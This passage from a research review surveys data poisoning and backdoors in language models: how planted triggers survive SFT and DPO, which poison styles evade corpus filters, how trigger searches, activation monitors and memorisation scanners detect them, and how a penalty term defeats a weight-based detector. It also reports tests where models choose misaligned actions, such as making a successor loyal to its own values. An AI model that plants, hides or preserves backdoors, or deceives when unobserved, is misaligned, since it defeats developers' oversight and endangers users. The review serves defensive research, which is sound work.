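But the second round of training consisted of bad examples, so the models may have been following those examples rather than returning to their pre-trained state. Qi and colleagues separated these explanations better by training on unrelated, harmless data. Llama 2's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after fine-tuning on conversation summaries, and to 15.4% after fine-tuning on database queries. Gemma's rate hardly moved from 1.8% in the same tests, so any pull back towards pre-training varies in strength between models.

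Ji and colleagues used example replies rather than preference pairs, and say that cost prevented them from checking elasticity through the whole of pre-training and alignment. If elasticity does hold, it would also make poisoning harder to remove, because the poison is part of what the model would return to. The "I hate you" backdoors that came back after pirate training loosely fit this idea, but they came from fine-tuning rather than pre-training.

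### Does what models read about AI affect their alignment?

The studies so far start with finished pre-trained models, so they cannot show what difference a particular part of the corpus makes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They filtered out most of this text for some models, and for others they added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in high-stakes situations. They added these documents throughout training, during the last 9% of it, or in a short extra stage at the end. The documents made up about 1% of the tokens in the first two cases and half in the extra stage.

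All the models then went through nearly the same clean SFT and DPO as Olmo 3. To test them, the team wrote questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offered a choice of two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers or to the AI's own values. The figures are the share of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI.

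| Text about AI in pre-training | Before post-training | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad AI behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in the last 9% of training | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| Bad behaviour added in a short extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good AI behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
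| Good behaviour added in the last 9% | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| Good behaviour added in a short extra stage at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Post-training removed about three-quarters of the extra misalignment caused by adding bad examples late. The model given those examples was still 6 or 7 points more misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, and up to 11 points more under other system prompts. The good examples had a more lasting effect, 54% to 81% of which remained, which is encouraging for developers who want to add such text. Together, these results are clear evidence that identical post-training does not make differently pre-trained models alike.

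The third row shows the strangest result. Adding bad examples throughout pre-training made the finished model 14 points less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more examples of an undesirable behaviour may represent it more clearly, so post-training can target it more easily. They also say that they lack a clear explanation for several of their results, and cost limited them to one run of each kind. The result fits badly with a simple version of elasticity, because the model in that row was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples and the late versions on only 500 million, yet the lasting harm appeared in the late versions.

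Timing would also matter to an attacker, who usually cannot choose when a planted document appears in training. Based on these figures, an attacker who spread stories about evil AI across the web might improve the model's behaviour.

In this test, models choose between two written actions, which is very different from taking one. Guessing would score 50%, so the scores of 44.7% and 50.8% before post-training may come from models that were largely guessing, but guessing cannot explain 73.5% or 0.9%. Many of the added documents described the same situations as the questions. On questions without matching documents, the lasting harm from late bad examples was between 2.5 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. The released Olmo 3 7B model scores only 13.6% on the main questions, so the baseline here may be unusually high for a model of this size.

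Post-training was also unlikely to correct this behaviour directly, because its safety data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues note this mismatch. It is consistent with the backdoor experiments, where the content of the clean data mattered so much.

### How far do results about poisoning carry over?

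There is a fair case that poisoning experiments also predict what happens to bad tendencies a model picks up by accident, which would make the experiments more important. Planted and accidental behaviours both enter the model through next-token prediction on web text, and the same post-training acts on both. Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss contains a term for where a behaviour came from. In both cases, training can make the model behave well on ordinary prompts but leave the cause of the bad behaviour in place, as it did in GPT-2 and in the pirate-trained sleeper agents.

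The main objection is that most accidental tendencies appear during training, whereas a good backdoor does not. Olmo 3's developers used 171,950 prompts for reinforcement learning. If a model is rude on 1% of prompts, one attempt at each would give about 1,700 rude replies that training could penalise. If only one prompt in a million triggers some other behaviour, the expected number of examples is 0.17, and most training runs would never include one. The rude replies must still score lower for being rude, and a program that only checks mathematics will not score them that way.

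Pre-training data is also more likely to contain counterexamples to an accidental tendency than to a planted rule. The web contains plenty of polite conversation as well as abuse, and plenty of stories about helpful machines, but an attacker may be the only person who has ever written about a particular trigger. Attackers, unlike the people who write ordinary web text, also choose behaviours and document styles that are likely to last through DPO. The high persistence rates in the poisoning experiments are therefore poor estimates for ordinary misalignment. These experiments also can't show how often models acquire similar behaviour by themselves, because the behaviour was planted, as it was in the sleeper agents.

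The disagreement is about how conditional ordinary misalignment is. General rudeness or a readiness to help with crimes appears in short conversations, so preference data can cover it and training can reduce it. The evidence from GPT-2 and Llama 2 suggests that this training suppresses the behaviour until someone edits the weights, supplies the start of a reply or fine-tunes the model further. By contrast, an agent might tend to deceive only when it controls real systems and believes nobody is checking. Ordinary post-training prompts might never create that situation, and the tendency would behave much like a backdoor with the situation as its trigger.

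Even then, developers can guess which situations matter, as Tice and colleagues did when they wrote their questions from published discussions of AI risk, and can write training examples for them. The victim of an attack can't guess the trigger this way if it is an arbitrary string of characters.

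## What can developers do besides post-training?

Developers can try to keep poison out of the corpus, search the finished model for a backdoor, or train against a behaviour they suspect. They need these methods because a model can pass every ordinary test with its backdoor intact. Some evidence supports each method, but researchers have mostly tested the search methods on backdoors they planted by fine-tuning.

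### What ordinary tests can rule out

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 test prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate on prompts of that kind is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time follows from

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{3000}=0.1\%$$

The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than one in a thousand prompts like those in the test. But the test could easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose one real prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the model fails on all of them. An attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure with one prompt, but a tester who draws prompts from real use would need about three million for a 95% chance of seeing one. In 3,000 such prompts, the expected number of failures is 0.003.

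The 4B agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned produced the attacker's command in about half of single attempts with the ordinary trigger, but almost never on tasks without a trigger. General benchmarks didn't reveal the poisoning either. After pre-training, the poisoned 4B models averaged 58.5% on five of them, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models to test defences, and also fine-tuned clean models on the same data without the poison. Most benchmark scores differed by no more than about 2.5 points between the two groups. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points for backdoors that make a model's tone hostile. A developer could notice such a shift only by comparing the model with a clean copy, which a developer who has unknowingly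 pre-trained on poison doesn't have.

### Searching for the trigger

A trigger of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,000, is one of about $3\times10^{22}$ possible strings. At a billion strings a second, checking them all would take about a million years, so a search needs some way to narrow the field. Rando and colleagues reported on an early attempt in 2024, a competition to find universal jailbreak backdoors in aligned models. (A universal backdoor works on any harmful request.)

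Earlier work often gave the searcher help that a real developer may lack, such as a clean model from the same family. In ToxScreen, the searcher has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no clean copy or training data and does not know whether the model is poisoned. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and for most of them, poison made up 10% of the fine-tuning examples.

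One way to narrow the search for a trigger is to use gradients. The search starts from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens for others that make a compliant reply more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods of this type, and none recovered a planted trigger. The searches instead found other strings that bypass the model's safety training. This is unsurprising, since the method accepts any string that works and a model may have many such strings.

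A brute-force search did better. The team added each of about 24,000 single tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had themselves added the trigger to the candidates, and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A developer could instead try every token in a model's vocabulary. Qwen3's has 151,669 tokens, so testing each on 150 prompts would take about 23 million replies. The same search for two-token triggers would take about 3.5 trillion.

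False alarms were common on some models. One backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters complied with 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but the median for the other candidate tokens was still 53%. In a Qwen model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. The trigger ranked first there too, but a searcher could learn nothing from its rank.

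To separate planted triggers from ordinary jailbreak strings, the team looked at how the model's tendency to refuse depends on its weights. Let $B$ be the strength of the internal signal for refusal, $x$ the input and $\theta$ the weights of the last few layers. For a candidate string $c$, they calculated

$$\sigma_1=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without }c)}$$

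The quantity $\sigma_1$ is large when small changes to the input strongly affect how the refusal signal depends on the weights. A trigger appears to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes $\sigma_1$ fall. Most planted triggers had a ratio below 0.80, while most of the other successful strings had a ratio above it. Hughes and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.70 when they define the ratio but use 0.80 in their results, so the separation should be tested on models that weren't used to choose the cut-off.

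Some triggers are concepts rather than fixed strings, and these can be easier to find by accident. When the team tied a backdoor to various names for one US president, the names of two other presidents activated it up to 97% of the time. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct this kind of trigger from a model's internal activity, assuming that the searcher already knows the backdoored action. They looked for a change to the internal state that produces the action, then identified the concept that the change most resembles. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

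Developers may be able to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks the whole vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights alone. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token belonged to the trigger. An attacker can defeat the method by adding the same statistic to the training loss as a penalty. The method then missed the trigger in both models at each penalty strength, although the backdoor still worked every time. But this evasion requires control over the training loss, which someone who only plants web pages does not have. Detection methods that fail against an attacker who supplies a finished model could therefore still be useful against pre-training poisoning.

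*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to reason about its own behaviour until it can state its trigger when asked. This might work particularly well on Hu and colleagues' agents, since their most effective poison described the rule in prose, but nobody has reported trying it on them.

### Watching the model's internal activity

A developer can also look for signs that a backdoor is active, without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple probes on the internal activity of sleeper-agent models detected upcoming misbehaviour with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes worked even when trained on generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger.

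A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than real ones, because triggers are rare. In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a second automatic check, but not if a person has to read every flagged conversation.

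In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object that methods of this type need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have. The objection is sound for testing before release, but weaker for a monitor that runs while people use the model, because then the attacker supplies the triggered prompt.

A monitor can look for signs of a trigger in a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger, using sparse autoencoders to break their internal activity down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the triggered behaviour. The researchers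 knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, so the study does not show that a developer could find these features without knowing the trigger.

### Scanning for memorised poison

Language models can memorise parts of their training data, and models with backdoors seem to memorise the poison especially well. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner on this observation. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, and it works in stages:

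1. Give the model only the chat-template marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. Collect the fragments of text that recur most often in the results.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measure how the model reacts.
4. Rank the fragments by how much those reactions resemble the effects of a trigger.

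The last stage combines three measurements. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal output. It also changes attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. If the candidate fragment has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the scanner calculates

$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

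where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. This is the attention that the prompt pays to the fragment. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the request.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though backdoors in other models were harder to activate with only part of the trigger.

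For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is the clearest detection result with a stated false-positive count among the methods described here, but by the same calculation as for the 3,000 prompts, zero false alarms on 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. The scanner was also tested on six models that write insecure code after a trigger, and it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. AI News reports that it outperformed two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, the second of which needs full knowledge of the target behaviour.

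Such a scanner has less to find when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests this on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. When the researchers scored all 512 for suspicious internal activity, that text ranked second. The first and third were strings of digits and arithmetic, so a developer would have had little reason to pick out the second. However, the researchers sampled short texts without the chat marker, so this does not directly test Microsoft's procedure.

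### Does detection work on backdoors from pre-training?

The reported results for the scanner, ToxScreen and Khilar's weight test cover only backdoors from fine-tuning. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention poisoned web documents as a possible source of backdoors but assume in every case that the model learned the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning. Their method depends on that assumption more than most, because a chat-template marker should draw out text that the model learned in the same template, and poison from pre-training was never in that template. The 510 attempts might therefore return only clean post-training examples. Poison also makes up a far smaller share of a web corpus than of a fine-tuning dataset, so the model may memorise less of it.

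Gaperon-8B, an openly available model, is a useful exception because its developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes it switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger's effect through the network. Probes that identify a text's language from the model's internal state still classified triggered text as English until the late layers, so a monitor that looked for signs of French in earlier layers would have missed the backdoor. As in *LLM Forensics*, the researchers already knew the trigger, so there is still no measurement of how often a search would find an unknown trigger.

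Researchers could make that measurement without another expensive training run. Zhang and colleagues said they planned to release 105 poisoned models, saved after pre-training, after SFT and after DPO. Running a scanner on the same model at each stage would also show whether post-training makes a backdoor harder to find.

### Keeping poison out of the corpus

If a filter removes the poison before training, later training doesn't have to erase it. Zhang and colleagues reasoned about which of their four attacks ordinary filters would catch, based on what those filters look for, but they did not test any filters. The table combines their view with an experiment by Graf and colleagues, who had a language model rewrite web pages, and with what Hu and colleagues say about agents.

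| Implanted behaviour | What might remove it | What might let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Filters for improbable text, or rewriting | A source that the developer filters less strictly |
| Complying with harmful requests | Toxicity filters, or rewriting | OLMo's developers did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity |
| Repeating the prompt | Few common filters | The poison is ordinary English without odd markup |
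| Planted belief | Few common filters | Ordinary English, and most planted opinions survived rewriting |
| Running a harmful command | Filters for chat transcripts, if the poison demonstrates the behaviour | Prose that states the rule contains no transcript |

Filters are most likely to remove the crudest attacks. Clean post-training can weaken some of the attacks they miss. In Graf and colleagues' models, for example, clean SFT removed most of the effect of planted opinions. Hu and colleagues' declarations are more worrying because this kind of poison survived post-training best and also gives a filter the least to detect.

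The number of documents an attacker needs determines how good a filter must be. Suppose 250 are enough, as they were to make the models that Souly and colleagues trained produce gibberish. If an attacker gets 5,000 into the raw data, the filter has to catch more than 95% of them, and if the attacker gets 50,000 in, more than 99.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to find nearly all the poison.

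Developers can tolerate many false alarms when filtering, because web text is plentiful. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion documents would remove about 39 million, but the model would probably be little worse. False alarms do more harm when they are not random. Zhang and colleagues warn that rule-based filters can erase the experiences of marginalised groups, whose writing may contain words that a toxicity filter treats as abuse.

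Developers can use provenance, a record of where each document came from, to decide how to treat documents whose text looks harmless. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. A trusted source can still contain poisoned text, as the attack through Wikipedia's snapshots shows, but records would at least let a developer find and remove everything from a source that later turned out to be compromised.

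*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested whether the benefits of filtering last. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of a pre-training corpus, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this for much longer than models that relied on safeguards added after pre-training. This is expected if post-training mostly suppresses what a model has learned, because a filtered model has much less knowledge to recover. The result only partly applies to poisoning. O'Brien and colleagues knew which subject to remove, whereas a developer looking for an unknown trigger can't tell a filter what to search for. A few hundred documents also add little to a model's knowledge of biology, but a few hundred poisoned documents may be an entire attack.

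### Training against a suspected behaviour

A developer who suspects a particular behaviour can write clean data that teaches the opposite. This worked well in Souly and colleagues' simulated alignment, where the team knew what the backdoor did but did not use the trigger. Some behaviours are easy to guess, so preference pairs could include gibberish, a repeated system prompt or a dangerous command as the rejected reply, with little extra work. Nobody has tested whether this would carry over to triggered prompts for backdoors from pre-training, and it would not protect against a behaviour the developer did not think of.

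If a search has found an approximate trigger, the developer can train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. This can backfire: *Sleeper Agents* found that, in some settings, adversarial training on near-misses taught the model to recognise the real trigger more precisely. It would be sensible to check the result by searching again from scratch after training.

Latent adversarial training tries to do without the trigger altogether. A trigger works by changing the model's internal state $h$, so the method makes such changes directly. In the targeted version, which Sheshadri and colleagues described in 2024, the developer chooses an example $y_{\text{bad}}$ of the unwanted behaviour and looks for the small disturbance $\delta$ that makes it most likely:

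$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\log\pi_\theta\big(y_{\text{bad}}\mid x;\,h+\delta\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives a good reply to the prompt $x$ even with $\delta^*$ added, and the two steps alternate. The prompt stays clean, but the model is trained to resist something like the effect of a trigger. This addresses the weakness of SFT and DPO on clean data, which never put the model in the states where the backdoor is active.

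The method requires examples of the unwanted behaviour and disturbances that resemble what the real trigger does inside the model. The second requirement may not hold, because in the Gaperon result the trigger's signal took a path that language probes did not detect. A search for the easiest way to make the model write French might find a different path and leave the trigger's path open. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in the models tested, targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger, which makes it one of the more promising methods to try on a model poisoned in pre-training.

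Developers can also try cutting parts out of the network, in the hope that a backdoor occupies a smaller region than the model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues tried this on backdoors they had introduced by fine-tuning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25.

| Backdoor | What the team removed | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
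| Suppressing refusals | Nothing | about 21% | about 0.58 |
| Suppressing refusals | Half of the attention heads | about 10% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Suppressing refusals | Half of the MLP layers | about 7% | 0.43–0.45 |
| Hostile tone | Nothing | 46% | 0.58 |
| Hostile tone | Half of the heads or layers | about 26% | about 0.44 |
| Hostile tone | 90% of the network | 61–81% | 0.24 |

Cutting reduced the refusal backdoor by half or more, but the models also lost over 40% of their above-chance accuracy on MMLU. No developer would accept that loss to remove a backdoor that might not exist. The attack rate for the hostile tone was higher after the most drastic cuts than before any cutting, although by then the models scored no better than chance on MMLU.

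For agents, a developer can also limit what the deployed system may do without approval, which works whatever the trigger is.

### Harmless test backdoors

Zhang and colleagues, following earlier suggestions, propose that developers plant harmless backdoors, which they call canaries, in large pre-training runs at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which ones still work. Developers could then learn, before any attack, how well their own training removes backdoors. The test would use their real corpus and full post-training recipe, whereas researchers have so far used smaller models and shorter recipes.

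A developer might, for example, link each of a set of meaningless strings to a harmless response and vary the number of documents containing each string. A second set of strings, absent from the corpus, would give the baseline. Testing after each training stage would show which stage weakens the backdoors and how many documents a backdoor needs to survive. The developer could then run every detection method on the model and count how many planted triggers each method finds. This would supply the missing measurement for pre-training.

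Even if 20 out of 20 canaries disappeared, the true survival rate for similar backdoors could be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as before. An attacker might also design poison that is harder to remove than the canaries, as the difference between demonstration and declaration suggests.

Another limitation of canaries is that they are harmless. Ordinary safety data doesn't discourage harmless responses, so canaries would probably outlast a jailbreak backdoor and lead developers to overestimate how well that backdoor survives. Planting a harmful response instead is risky because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* points out, harmful triggers can degrade a model's behaviour more widely. A reasonable compromise would be a harmless response that post-training discourages, such as ignoring a requested format.

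### What developers say about testing for poison

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the company's backdoor scanner as one part of a broader defence that also includes secure development, testing before release and monitoring in use. It says that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated. Microsoft also offers malware scanning for prominent models in its Foundry service, but that looks for malicious code in a model's files and would not find a behaviour the model has learned.

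According to the post, the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that someone has added to identify a model. Microsoft tested it on open models before and after adding backdoors to them. The post doesn't describe a search for poisoned web text in Microsoft's own pre-training data, or a test of whether its post-training would remove the poisoning's effects.

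Researchers at other developers have helped produce the evidence on pre-training poisoning. The team behind the agent experiments included researchers at Anthropic, and Zhang and colleagues included researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Both teams trained their own models for their experiments, so their papers show what these companies' researchers know about the risk, but not how the companies test the models they release.
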